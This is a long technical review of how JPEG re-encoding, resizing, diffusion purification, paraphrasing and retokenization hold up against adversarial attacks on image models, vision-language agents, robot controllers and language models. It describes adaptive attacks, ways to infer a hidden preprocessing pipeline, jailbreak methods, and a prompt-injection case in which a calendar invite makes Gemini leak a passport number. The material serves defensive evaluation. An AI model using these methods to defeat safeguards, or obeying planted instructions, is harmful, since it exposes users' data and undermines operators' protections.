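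An attacker who takes many small steps sees a new random draw at each one, so the draws average out along the way. Explicitly averaging several draws at each step helps only when the randomness is strong. When Gao and colleagues added heavy noise (σ = 0.5) to ImageNet images and allowed 1,000 gradient computations, an attack with 100 steps and ten draws per step succeeded 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for an attack with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

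So these defenses were weaker than their defeat by a specialized method had suggested, because an ordinary attack could have broken them given some time. A later defense, BaRT, used a pool of 25 randomized transformations, and other researchers broke it after three years. Retraining the model to cope with the transformations removed most of the protection, which is consistent with the trade-off between robustness and invariance.

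More recent tests give similar results. *DRIFT* (2025) attacked JPEG and BaRT with BPDA and EOT on four image classifiers. Accuracy fell to 0% on all four with JPEG, and to between 0% and about 11% with BaRT. The paper also proposes a new defense that kept about 60% accuracy on one network, but that figure comes from the defense's own developers, and the 2018 defenses looked about as good in their own developers' tests.

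Adaptive attacks also work on systems much newer than photo classifiers. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that read the pages of web shops, where a seller could plant an altered picture. Against attackers who didn't know about the defense, agents kept 40.0% accuracy with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attacker knew which transformation the agent used, accuracy fell to 8.3% and 12.1%. The informed attacker had three versions of each attack and needed only one to work, which must explain part of the drop. The figures are rough because the test used 60 pages, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

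Purification is harder to attack because t is itself a large network that runs many times for each image. An exact gradient has to pass back through every run, which takes a lot of memory. *DRIFT* leaves the results row for DiffPure, a well-known purifier, blank because this calculation didn't fit on the hardware used. The missing result shouldn't count in the defense's favor. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) solves the memory problem by recomputing intermediate results instead of storing them all. Memory use then doesn't grow with the number of purification steps, so the attacker can use exact gradients and average them too.

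### Attackers who see only the answers

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker has a copy of the model. Attackers of a commercial service can usually only submit pictures and read the labels that come back, but they can still use a decision-based attack. This starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it toward the original in small steps, checking the label each time to keep the picture just on the wrong side of the boundary between the two labels. The closer the final picture is to the original, the better the attack.

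Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2023) found in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* that transformations interfere surprisingly well with attacks that rely on querying the system, if the attacker doesn't know about them. On an ImageNet classifier with no transformation, a standard attack had to change images by an average of 3.7, measured as the L2 norm. When the system first resized or compressed the images without the attacker's knowledge, the attack needed a change of 28.5. The transformation maps many neighboring images to the same output, so the attacker wastes queries on changes that never reach the model. In one test, the attack stopped improving after about 10,000 queries, still well short of what an informed attacker achieved.

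An informed attacker avoids the waste by exploiting idempotence, the property that t(t(x)) = t(x). Suppose the service shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker shrinks the picture to that size before submitting it, so t leaves it unchanged and the attacker is in effect querying f directly. The search then runs as it would on an undefended model and ends with a small adversarial picture, s.

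What remains is to find a full-size picture z that looks like the original x and shrinks to exactly s. Because resizing is multiplication by M, the attacker needs the smallest change d for which M(x + d) = s. There are many solutions, as the full-size picture has far more pixels than the small one. The smallest is

d = M⁺(s − Mx),

where M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M. Any other solution equals d plus some pattern that M erases. Such a pattern is always perpendicular to d, so adding it can only make the total change longer.

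For example, suppose t shrinks two pixels to one and the attacker wants the result to rise by r. If t keeps the first pixel and drops the second, as nearest-neighbor resizing does, the attacker only has to raise the first pixel by r. If t averages the two, the smallest change that works is to raise both by r, which has length √2 · r. Averaging therefore forces the attacker to make a larger change, but only by a fixed factor of √2.

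The results follow this pattern. The table gives the average change that one standard attack, HopSkipJump, needed. On the bare model it needed 3.6.

| Transformation | Attacker unaware | Attacker informed |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping the edges | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Resizing, nearest-neighbor | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Resizing, bicubic (weighted blend) | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Resizing, bilinear (simpler blend) | 25.5 | 6.0 |
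| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| A neural codec | 25.1 | 15.8 |

JPEG needs a different method because it rounds its output, so the attacker can't move smoothly through the possible outputs. Sitawarin and colleagues compressed each query before sending it, which concentrates the search on changes that survive compression. They then used a smooth approximation of JPEG to work back to the original picture. The informed attacker needed a smaller change to fool the model with JPEG than without it, perhaps because rounding can turn a small, well-placed change into a larger one.

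The neural codec resisted attack best. Neural codecs are not idempotent, so an image that has already passed through one changes again on the second pass, and the attacker can't craft an image that reaches the model f unchanged. Across eight versions of such codecs, the best-informed attack still needed a change of between 6.6 and 15.8. It is hard to tell how much of this resistance is real protection and how much comes from a weakness in the attack, which Sitawarin and colleagues designed assuming idempotence.

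Something similar happened with purifiers in 2018. Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN, which replaces an image of a handwritten digit with the nearest one its generator can produce. They found adversarial images that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would leave unchanged, but the real one altered them and the attack failed. They then used BPDA, which succeeded only 45% of the time. In both cases, the transformation resisted attack partly because it fell short of producing a true canonical form.

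### Finding out which transformation is in place

Before adapting to a transformation, an attacker has to learn what it is. Sitawarin and colleagues did this by guessing and checking. They began with two images that get different labels even though they differ in only one pixel, by the smallest possible amount. Such a pair sits on the model's decision boundary, so almost any further change that reaches the model will alter at least one of the two labels.

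Next they guessed a transformation, such as bilinear resizing to 224 pixels, and changed both pictures in ways it would erase. If the guess was right, the model received the same inputs as before and both labels stayed the same. If it was wrong, some of the change usually reached the model and flipped a label. Repeating the check with new changes made a false match unlikely.

In tests on image classifiers hosted on Hugging Face, a public model-sharing site where the right answer could be looked up afterwards, identifying a crop took 52 queries on average and identifying a JPEG quality setting took 70. An arbitrary resize took 632, but only about 49 if the attacker tried common sizes first. An attacker has to identify the transformation only once and can then use the result for every later picture. The method depends on the right transformation being on the list of guesses, so an unusual,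 unpublished one would be harder to find.

Vision-language models answer in text, so an attacker has no fixed set of labels to watch, but *Steal the Patch Size* (Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting errors can reveal a model's patch size. These models cut a picture into square patches and turn each one into a token. Hu and colleagues drew grids of colored squares and asked how many squares there were along each side. When the width of the squares was a whole multiple of the patch size, every border fell between two patches, each patch contained a single color, and the model miscounted. Accuracy plotted against the width of the squares therefore dips at regular intervals, and the distance between dips gives the patch size, which was 14 pixels for Claude 3.7 and 16 for GPT-4.1-mini.

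GPT-4o showed no dips at first, which suggested that it resized every picture to one fixed size. Hu and colleagues then placed the grid on a larger black canvas of width L. If the system shrinks the canvas to width S and uses patches of width P, the dips should come every PL/S pixels. With a canvas of 448 pixels, they came every 14, so S/P = 32. Several pairs of S and P fit that ratio, so Hu and colleagues resized test pictures to each candidate S before sending them. Resizing to 512 pixels changed the answers least, which makes the patches 16 pixels wide.

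The full procedure used about 48,000 queries per setting, but a smaller run that costs $10 to $50 also shows the dips. For open models such as Qwen, anyone can check the inferred values against the published ones.

Knowing the preprocessing pipeline helped Hu and colleagues' attack, though less than in Sitawarin and colleagues' tests. Hu and colleagues prepared altered pictures using other models and sent them to GPT-4o. The attack succeeded 78.5% of the time without knowledge of the pipeline and 86.5% with it. For Claude 3.7, the rates were 13.5% and 18.5%. Knowing the pipeline also let them target one model without affecting the other as often, since pictures tuned for GPT-4o worked on Claude only 4.5% of the time. The gain may have been small because the attack without this knowledge already used random crops and flips during preparation, which gave it some tolerance for unknown preprocessing.

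Hu and colleagues suggest random preprocessing as a countermeasure and acknowledge that their method may fail if a system resizes at random or crops according to content. Random preprocessing would hide the exact settings, but an attacker who knows roughly what the random choices are could still average over them.

Keeping t secret therefore delays attackers. The delay helps when queries are expensive or the service blocks suspicious accounts, and Gao and colleagues agree that random transformations hinder attackers who have few queries and don't know the details. They add that such attackers can still work out the transformation from outside, unless the range of random choices keeps changing. An operator who relies on secrecy should at least assume that attackers will eventually discover t, because a few dozen queries or $50 is a low barrier.

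### What a fair test requires

A system's robustness is its accuracy under the worst attack within the budget. Testers can try only some attacks, so the accuracy they measure is an upper bound on robustness. Adaptive attacks usually give a much tighter bound than non-adaptive ones, which often give a very loose one. With random resizing, for example, the result fell from 98.3% to 0% under an adaptive attack.

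The way a tester combines several attacks also affects the measured accuracy. Suppose one attack fools the model on half the pictures and another fools it on the other half. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture reduces it to 0%. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the most successful attack for each picture and then averaging the results over all pictures.

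An attack can fail because the defense is good or because the attack is broken, and some results reveal a broken attack. White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, since the attacker has more information. Attacks that take many steps should beat single-step attacks. Allowing larger changes to the picture should bring more success, and with no limit, success should reach 100%, because the attacker could replace the whole picture. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial pictures that a gradient-based attack misses. Thermometer encoding failed the first of these checks in its developers' own results. It was 67% accurate on pictures prepared on a different model but 80% accurate under the white-box attack, which should have been at least as strong.

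A defense can also look stronger than it is when the attack used to test it gets too little computation. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) appropriately tests its purifier with BPDA and EOT, but to save computation it stops the attack after 20 steps with eight random draws each. That makes 160 gradient computations per recording, fewer than Gao and colleagues needed for any of the five defenses they broke. Athalye and colleagues argue that limits on the attacker's computing power are not meaningful, since a defense that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust.

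Nasr and colleagues complain that language model researchers have largely forgotten these lessons and mostly test defenses on fixed collections of old attack prompts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, also says that evaluations "need to be adaptive" in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December. In CAISI's own experiment with planted instructions, the best existing attack hijacked an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time, while attacks that testers had written for that model succeeded 81% of the time.

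CAISI also recommends counting repeated attempts. On a set of five harmful tasks, average attack success rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. Repetition matters especially when t is random, because each attempt draws a new transformation. If a random transformation stopped 90% of attempts, and attempts were independent, an attacker with 25 tries would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

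Automated attacks may not be enough either, at least for text. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people tried over 250,000 times to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and succeeded at least once against every model.

Two papers from June 2026 describe procedures for applying this principle. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) separates two tests that are easy to confuse. Testing with attacks that the developers never saw shows whether the defense generalizes to other attacks of a known kind. Designing new attacks after the defense is finished shows whether it has only moved the weak spot. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for defenses that check an agent's actions. The attacker knows the defense's rules, and the tester reports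 the attack success rate, how much useful work the system still does compared with an undefended one, and how much the defense slows it down. The same protocol would suit input transformations.

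## How well do JPEG re-encoding and resizing protect image models?

JPEG re-encoding and resizing often work quite well against attackers who did not prepare for them. They work much less well when the attacker has made a coarse or large change to the image, because both transformations mainly discard fine detail.

### What JPEG throws away

A JPEG encoder first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two color values. It then usually lowers the resolution of the color values, which removes some color detail but no brightness detail, and divides each of the three layers into blocks of 8 by 8 values.

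Next, the encoder applies the discrete cosine transform to each block, which turns its 64 values into 64 coefficients:

F(u,v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ p(x,y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here p(x,y) is the block's value at position x, y, measured from middle gray. All four indices run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2, and every other C is 1. Each coefficient measures how strongly the block contains one wave pattern. F(0,0) is eight times the block's average, and F(7,7) measures the finest pattern, which alternates from pixel to pixel in both directions. The step is reversible, so the block can be recovered from its coefficients.

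The encoder then divides each coefficient by a step size from a quantization table and rounds the result to a whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by the same step size to display the picture.

Suppose a coefficient is 37 and its step is 16. The encoder computes 37/16 = 2.3 and rounds it to 2, so the decoder returns 32. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 39, the decoder still returns 32, so JPEG erases the change. If the attacker raises it to 41, then 41/16 = 2.6 rounds to 3 and the decoder returns 48, so a change of 4 in the coefficient becomes a change of 16 after decoding.

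JPEG removes noise because most fine-detail coefficients of ordinary photographs are close to zero. Zero is in the middle of its rounding interval, so a small shift can't reach a boundary and the encoder rounds it away. If a coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two boundaries, rounding doesn't make changes smaller on average. With a rounding step of 16, for example, a shift of 4 crosses a boundary a quarter of the time and becomes 16, so the average change is still 4.

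The steps are also much larger for fine detail. In the JPEG standard's example table for brightness, which common encoders use at quality 50, the step is 16 for F(0,0) and 99 for F(7,7). Raising and lowering alternate pixels of a flat gray block by 4 levels out of 255, in a checkerboard pattern, produces coefficients no larger than about 26. That is less than half the step of 99, and rounding removes the pattern completely. Brightening every pixel in the block by 4 levels instead changes F(0,0) by 32, which is exactly two steps, so the change survives. An attacker limited to changing each pixel by 4 levels can use either pattern.

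Lower JPEG quality settings use larger quantization steps. Compared with quality 50, the steps are half as large at quality 75 and five times as large at quality 10, up to a cap.

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested how well this erasure explains JPEG's protection. For each attacked picture, it predicted the share of coefficients that rounding would return to their clean values, then compared that share with how often the model answered correctly after JPEG. The rank correlation was 0.19 on photographs containing text and 0.26 on web-shop pages. Erasure is therefore part of the explanation, but the correlations are weak, so much of the variation must have other causes.

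### What the other transformations throw away

Shrinking an image by averaging each 2 by 2 block of pixels into one completely removes a one-pixel checkerboard, but preserves a checkerboard of larger squares if their edges line up with the blocks.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel's brightness. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 apart on the 0 to 255 scale. A change of 8 usually disappears, but it becomes a change of about 36 if it moves the pixel across a rounding boundary. Bit-depth reduction lacks JPEG's main advantage because pixel values don't cluster in the middle of a rounding interval, as JPEG's fine-detail coefficients do. It also rounds each pixel separately, so it can't distinguish fine noise from a broad shift in brightness.

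Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighborhood, which weakens fine patterns most. The common 3 by 3 Gaussian blur with width parameter σ = 1 reduces a checkerboard of one-pixel squares to about 1% of its original strength and a checkerboard of two-pixel squares to about 20%.

Diffusion purification works differently. A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise step by step. DiffPure, the best-known purifier of this type, first adds noise to the input:

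x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

where ε is random noise and a falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level t rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise. Details weaker than the noise are lost in it, including, ideally, the attacker's, and the model fills in plausible new ones. With too little noise the attack survives, and with too much the purifier redraws parts of the picture that matter.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) mapped how purifiers respond to small changes and found that they rarely reverse an attacker's change to recover the original picture. More often they smooth the change or push it in another direction. Diffusion purifiers also alter clean pictures considerably, while JPEG and blurring leave them nearly unchanged.

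### The first results

The early experiments used small classifiers. In a 2017 study, Das and colleagues attacked networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, and on German traffic signs. Compressing the attacked pictures more strongly reduced errors at first, but past a certain point errors increased again, probably because the compression was damaging the pictures. Against DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that fools the network, the steepest improvement came from just saving the picture as a JPEG at quality 100. Das and colleagues suspected that DeepFool mostly altered color, which JPEG reduces at every quality setting.

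Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018), in *SHIELD*, tested JPEG compression on a larger scale, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs. SHIELD compresses each 8 by 8 pixel block at a quality picked at random from 20, 40, 60 and 80, and combines several models retrained on compressed images. They reported that their compression methods eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks and 98% of gray-box attacks. The gray-box attacker had the model's parameters but didn't know about the defense. Attackers who knew about similar defenses soon defeated them.

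### Vision-language models

Most of the newer tests are on models that answer questions about pictures or act on them. In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that the model would do a different task from the one the user typed. A user might ask whether a picture contains cutlery, and the model would instead name an animal that isn't there.

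They prepared the pictures on one open model, MiniGPT4-llama2, and tested them on that model and four others: MiniGPT4-vicuna, InstructBLIP, BLIP-2 and BLIVA. Random resizing scaled the picture to between 299 and 331 pixels and padded it with black. Rotation turned it by up to 15 degrees in either direction, and JPEG re-encoding used quality 75. The table gives the attack success rate averaged over the five models.

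| Defense | MSCOCO photos | ImageNet photos | TextVQA photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 90% | 74% |
| Random resizing and padding | 16% | 30% | 26% |
| Random rotation | 17% | 29% | 24% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| Vote over five masked copies | 1% | 2% | 6% |

JPEG did better than resizing and rotation on all three collections. The best defense, SmoothVLM, blacked out a random 20% of the pixels in each of five copies of the picture and took a majority vote over the answers, which makes it a voting method related to randomized smoothing. Yang and colleagues tested every defense on the same attacked pictures, so the table only covers attacks that weren't tailored to the defense. Most of those attacks failed, but some succeeded.

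*Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports a similar result for a jailbreak image that succeeded 92% of the time on Qwen-VL. JPEG compression and blurring cut its success rate to a low level, and resizing and cropping also weakened the attack noticeably. Mild random noise, with a standard deviation of 1% or 2% of the brightness range, had little effect.

How well JPEG re-encoding protects a model also depends on how much the attacker can change the image. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) tested a JPEG-based defense called JPEG-DL on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, attacks reduced CLIP's accuracy from 83.3% to zero. With JPEG-DL, accuracy was 68.5% when the attacker could change each color value by up to 2/255, but only 33.4% at 4/255. In a separate captioning test that allowed larger changes,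 JPEG-DL raised one model's score on COCO photographs from 0.9 to only 5.2.

Transforming an image also does nothing against the parts of an attack that are outside the image. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered images and captions together, then transferred them to models that the attacker couldn't inspect. JPEG and bit-depth reduction performed poorly. In searches that matched images with text, defenses that replaced or deleted the altered words helped most, but they had an unrealistic advantage because they were given the words the attacker had changed.

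People sometimes alter pictures to protect themselves. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) adds a perturbation to personal photographs so that vision-language models reveal less personal information, such as age or race, about the people in them. On LLaVA-1.5, the perturbation cut the number of revealing words in descriptions by 59.8%. It also made the model refuse 72.7% of direct questions about such traits, compared with 2.8% for unaltered photographs.

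| Treatment of the protected picture | Revealing words suppressed | Direct questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 72.7% |
| Resized to 90% | 57.1% | 71.2% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 50.5% | 44.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 29.4% | 23.7% |

Although the perturbation could change each color value by up to 26/255, more than most attacks on classifiers allow, JPEG at quality 50 removed about half of the first effect and two-thirds of the second. Resizing removed almost nothing. The JPEG result is a weakness of PrivMark for the photograph's owner, but it's also good evidence that JPEG can erase a perturbation not designed to survive compression. To fix this weakness, Xing and colleagues suggest optimizing the perturbation over random transformations or restricting it to low frequencies.

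Attackers can use the same remedies, and they may need only a rough idea of the defense. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* attacked Qwen3-VL-8B on photographs containing text, with changes of at most 8/255. Some of the attacks were optimized to survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95. Accuracy rose as the defender's setting moved further below that range, from 60.1% at quality 30 to 66.9% at quality 20 and 76.7% at quality 10. Adding one attack optimized for qualities from 10 to 95, a range that included the defender's setting of 20, lowered accuracy at that setting from 70.6% to 58.5%, measured with a smooth version of JPEG.

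An attacker who optimizes through the actual defense does even better. The same paper describes an earlier test, PRAC, in which JPEG at quality 75 reduced attack success on Qwen3-VL from 93.3% to 21.6%. Optimizing the attack through JPEG raised it back to 53.3%, so JPEG still provided some protection, but far less than the 21.6% figure suggested.

Websites often resize and compress pictures, so an attacker has a practical reason to prepare for both. In the web-shop test, the attacker could alter one product photo by up to 64/255 per color value, which is visible but leaves the product recognizable. The best of the hardened attacks made the agent choose the wrong product on 37 of 60 pages. Shrinking the photo to half size, compressing it at quality 75 and enlarging it again only reduced that to 31 pages.

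### Robot-control models

An attacker can target a robot-control model by placing a printed patch where the robot's camera will see it. The attack usually counts as successful if the robot fails its task, so attack success rates need to be compared with how often the robot fails without the patch.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to generate patches that look like ordinary pictures. They tested the patches on two open models, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, in LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. With JPEG at quality 10, a setting that visibly damages pictures, OpenVLA still failed 90% of its runs and π0-FAST failed 100%, compared with about 23% and 14% without any patch or compression. With bit-depth reduction or added noise instead of JPEG, failure rates were 98% to 100%.

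A failure rate alone can't show whether the attack or the defense caused the failure. Even a patch with no attack in it raised failures to 39.5% for OpenVLA and 20.8% for π0-FAST, and compression at quality 10 may well confuse a robot too. Han and colleagues therefore also counted how often the robot made the movement the attacker wanted, such as standing still. This share stayed close to its undefended level under most settings. It fell most for OpenVLA at JPEG quality 10 and at 3 bits per color value, so strong compression interfered with the attack there. But it rarely restored the robot's ability to do the task.

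The patch also worked in print. When Han and colleagues put it in view of a real robot arm that was moving a slice of bread, the arm stopped, and it resumed when they removed the patch. The patch worked despite the changes that printing, lighting and the camera had already made to the image.

JPEG may have done so little partly because the patches were smoother than ones optimized pixel by pixel. Han and colleagues kept them close to what a diffusion model would draw, which left less fine detail for JPEG to remove.

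### What survives

*Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of coarseness. It studied backdoors, in which an attacker adds altered pictures to a model's training data so that a hidden pattern later triggers an answer the attacker chose. The pattern in this study was a faint one-pixel checkerboard.

A weak blur with σ = 0.5 leaves about a third of this pattern, and the attack still succeeded 95.97% of the time on CIFAR-10. With σ = 1 or 2, success fell to nearly zero. The attackers then switched to squares two pixels wide, and success under the stronger blurs rose to between 51% and 71%. On a 100-class selection from ImageNet, it rose from about 10–13% to 53–56%. They also raised the number of poisoned training pictures, from 20 to 100 on CIFAR-10 and from 520 to 650 on the ImageNet selection, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the coarser pattern.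 The coarser pattern should still have helped, because the blur with σ = 1 leaves about twenty times as much of it as of the original.

Frequency doesn't fully explain why JPEG stops attacks, however. Yang and colleagues penalized high frequencies when optimizing images for their prompt-injection attack, but JPEG at quality 75 still stopped most of it. A penalty discourages fine detail without ruling it out, and an attack may depend on a precise combination of coarse and fine changes that stops working when either is disturbed.

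Large adversarial changes survive JPEG re-encoding because they exceed its rounding steps. Larger steps can remove more of them but also discard more of the picture. On the web-shop pages, accuracy under attack was 68.3% with JPEG at quality 10 and no more than 40.0% at quality 60, but quality 10 also lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 7.5 points.

Instructions written as readable text are the hardest attack to remove, because a transformation that leaves a price label legible also leaves a planted instruction of the same size and contrast legible. The diffusion purifiers in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* kept most text readable when they processed the picture at full resolution. The user of a shopping agent wants this, but it gives no protection against a written command.

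A model does not necessarily follow text that survives re-encoding and resizing. Yang and colleagues also tried writing an instruction onto the picture, and on average it redirected the six models they tested only 4.41% of the time. Most of these were fairly old open models, so this is weak evidence about newer ones, which read text in pictures much better. The attack usually failed because the models did not follow the instruction, and image processing contributed nothing.

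### Diffusion purification under adaptive attack

Diffusion purification can be much stronger than JPEG against an attacker who doesn't know about it. On the web-shop pages, a version of the Divide-and-Conquer purifier kept 85.0% accuracy, while the best simple transformation that did no more harm on clean pages kept 40.0%. The purifier estimates which parts of the picture matter and adds more noise there, but a single noise level for the whole picture worked about as well. This suggests that nearly all of the robustness comes from adding and removing noise.

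It is harder to establish how much protection remains when the attacker knows about the purifier. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's originally reported accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 70.64%. The original tests included an adaptive attack, but its gradients were estimated with the adjoint method, a shortcut that avoids storing every denoising step. Both *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) and *NADD* (2026) cite later work showing that this shortcut can make a purifier look more robust than it is.

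BPDA is also a poor test of diffusion purifiers when it treats the purifier as the identity function to compute gradients. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains that these purifiers change even clean images a lot, so the attacker gets a misleading gradient.

An attack can also be weak when it takes its gradients from a trained stand-in for the defense. *Keep It Real* (2025) trained a neural network to imitate a diffusion purifier and used that network's gradients for the attack. With changes of up to 8/255, the defended model still classified 69% of 100 pictures correctly. Accuracy stayed that high mainly because the attack was weak, since an earlier attack had lowered it to 42.15% with changes of up to only 4/255. A second attack in the paper, on a purifier with only nine diffusion steps, took two days on two high-end graphics processors. It lowered accuracy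 to an average of 28.1% on 64 pictures that the system had classified correctly before the attack.

Evaluations of other purifiers can miss part of the gradient. CLIPure cleans a picture by repeatedly adjusting it to improve a score, and each adjustment uses a gradient. An attacker therefore needs to know how that gradient changes with the input to predict how the purifier will respond to a new change. *TARO* (2026) found that the usual evaluation left this out. It recalculated CLIPure's results with complete gradients and concluded that such defenses "can be severely mis-evaluated" without them.

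The current standard is therefore to take gradients through the whole denoising process and average them over random draws. *NADD*, which proposes its own purifier, uses 20 draws per step and tests on only 512 images because of the computation required. Some studies instead attack a shortened copy of the process, which takes less computation but works only as well as the copy matches the original.

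The results so far favor the attacker. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* describes purifiers as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks that compute gradients accurately, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, reports that attacks working back through the full denoising process have broken diffusion defenses for images. Accuracy fell to zero for JPEG on the older classifiers, but it doesn't always fall that far for purifiers, and attacking a purifier takes much more computation. Still, reported robustness has repeatedly shrunk when someone computed the gradients properly, so a high figure from an approximate attack deserves little trust.

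## How well do paraphrasing and retokenization protect language models?

Paraphrasing, the text counterpart of image purification, rewrites the untrusted text, while retokenization changes only how the tokenizer splits it. Both methods stop many attacks that depend on an exact string, and paraphrasing usually stops more. Neither has worked well against attackers who tune their text against the defended model, and retokenization can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests.

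### Early tests on older models

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested paraphrasing against gibberish suffixes on a third small open model, Guanaco-7B. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Model | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased | No suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Guanaco, as on Vicuna, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. Alpaca complied with most requests anyway. Paraphrasing brought its compliance rate slightly below its no-suffix rate only because ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing, sometimes refused to reword a harmful request, so Alpaca never received it. Some of the protection therefore came from ChatGPT's safety training rather than the rewording.

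Yang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested both defenses on Vicuna and Llama 2 against more kinds of jailbreak in *LightDefense*. The attacks included GCG, the suffix search that Jain and colleagues used; AutoDAN, which evolves text to put around the request; PAIR, which has another language model reword the request until the target answers; DeepInception, which sets the request inside nested fictional scenes; and SAP30, a collection of attack prompts written partly by a language model.

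| Attack | Vicuna, no defense | Vicuna, paraphrased | Vicuna, retokenized | Llama 2, no defense | Llama 2, paraphrased | Llama 2, retokenized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 20% | 42% | 32% | 4% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 70% | 76% | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| PAIR | 88% | 26% | 76% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 8% | 40% |
| SAP30 | 83% | 58% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

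Paraphrasing did not reduce DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna, presumably because rewording the prompt leaves its story intact. PAIR's prompts are also fluent, yet paraphrasing cut their success rate from 88% to 26%, so fluency alone doesn't make an attack robust to paraphrasing. PAIR finds its prompts by repeated trial against one model, and some of them may depend on particular wording.

Retokenization did worse than paraphrasing on Vicuna against every attack except DeepInception, against which neither defense helped. On Llama 2, retokenization stopped most GCG attacks but raised the success of the other four. Yang and colleagues tested both methods as baselines for their own defense, so they had little reason to tune them. Poor tuning could explain weak protection, but it less obviously explains why retokenization made Llama 2 easier to attack.

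### The paraphraser as a target

An attacker can also attack the paraphraser. The attacker would first find a string s that makes the target model f misbehave, then find an input x that the paraphraser t rewrites as s, so that t(x) = s. The attack on image resizing had the same two steps.

Jain and colleagues showed that the second step is possible for text. They used Llama-2-7B-chat as the paraphraser and, with access to its parameters, searched for an input that would make it output a chosen attack string. The paraphraser returned all ten tokens of the string. They gave only one demonstration, and they expected the attack to be much harder when the attacker knows neither the paraphrasing model nor its prompt.

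Text is easier to attack than images in one respect. An altered image has to stay close to the original, but usually nobody inspects a prompt, so an attacker's prompt can contain any text that fits within the model's input limit. The main obstacle in 2023 was the amount of computation required. The suffix search used 513,000 model evaluations, and Jain and colleagues estimated that text attacks of this kind took 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks. They argued that a defense that makes the search even harder might therefore be more useful for text than it had been for images, unless someone found a better way to search.

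A paraphraser can also fail without being attacked. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), a study of adversarial text, researchers gave GPT-4o a paraphrasing prompt recommended in earlier work. The model consistently returned a sentence about its training cutoff date instead of a paraphrase, until the researchers wrote clearer instructions. A tester who overlooked such a failure in a jailbreak test would count every attack as blocked, because the attack text would never reach the target.

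### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

The most informative experiment on paraphrasing is in Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It tested Gemini as an assistant that can read and change a user's calendar. The conversation already contains the user's passport number when the user asks for a summary of a meeting invitation. An attacker wrote the invitation to include instructions to copy the passport number into the event's description. The attack succeeds only if Gemini makes a working function call that contains the right number.

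The planted text had to work in 500 conversations that the attacker had not seen while developing it. The researchers generated such texts with three automated attacks and reported the best one from each. Beam Search starts with a direct request and adds random tokens that make Gemini more likely to comply. Actor Critic and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) use language models to write and revise the instructions in ordinary language. TAP needs only Gemini's answers, while the other two also use its output probabilities.

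| Attack on Gemini 2.0 | No defense | Paraphrasing, attacker unaware | Paraphrasing, attacker informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 53.0% | 31.2% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| TAP | 100% | 77.4% | 95.2% |

When the attacker was unaware of the defense, Beam Search lost the most effectiveness, because a paraphraser tends to drop its random tokens and leave a direct request, which Gemini often ignores. TAP lost the least because its instructions work through their meaning. For example, Shi and colleagues show an instruction disguised as an urgent notice about server maintenance, and a faithful paraphrase would still contain the same demand.

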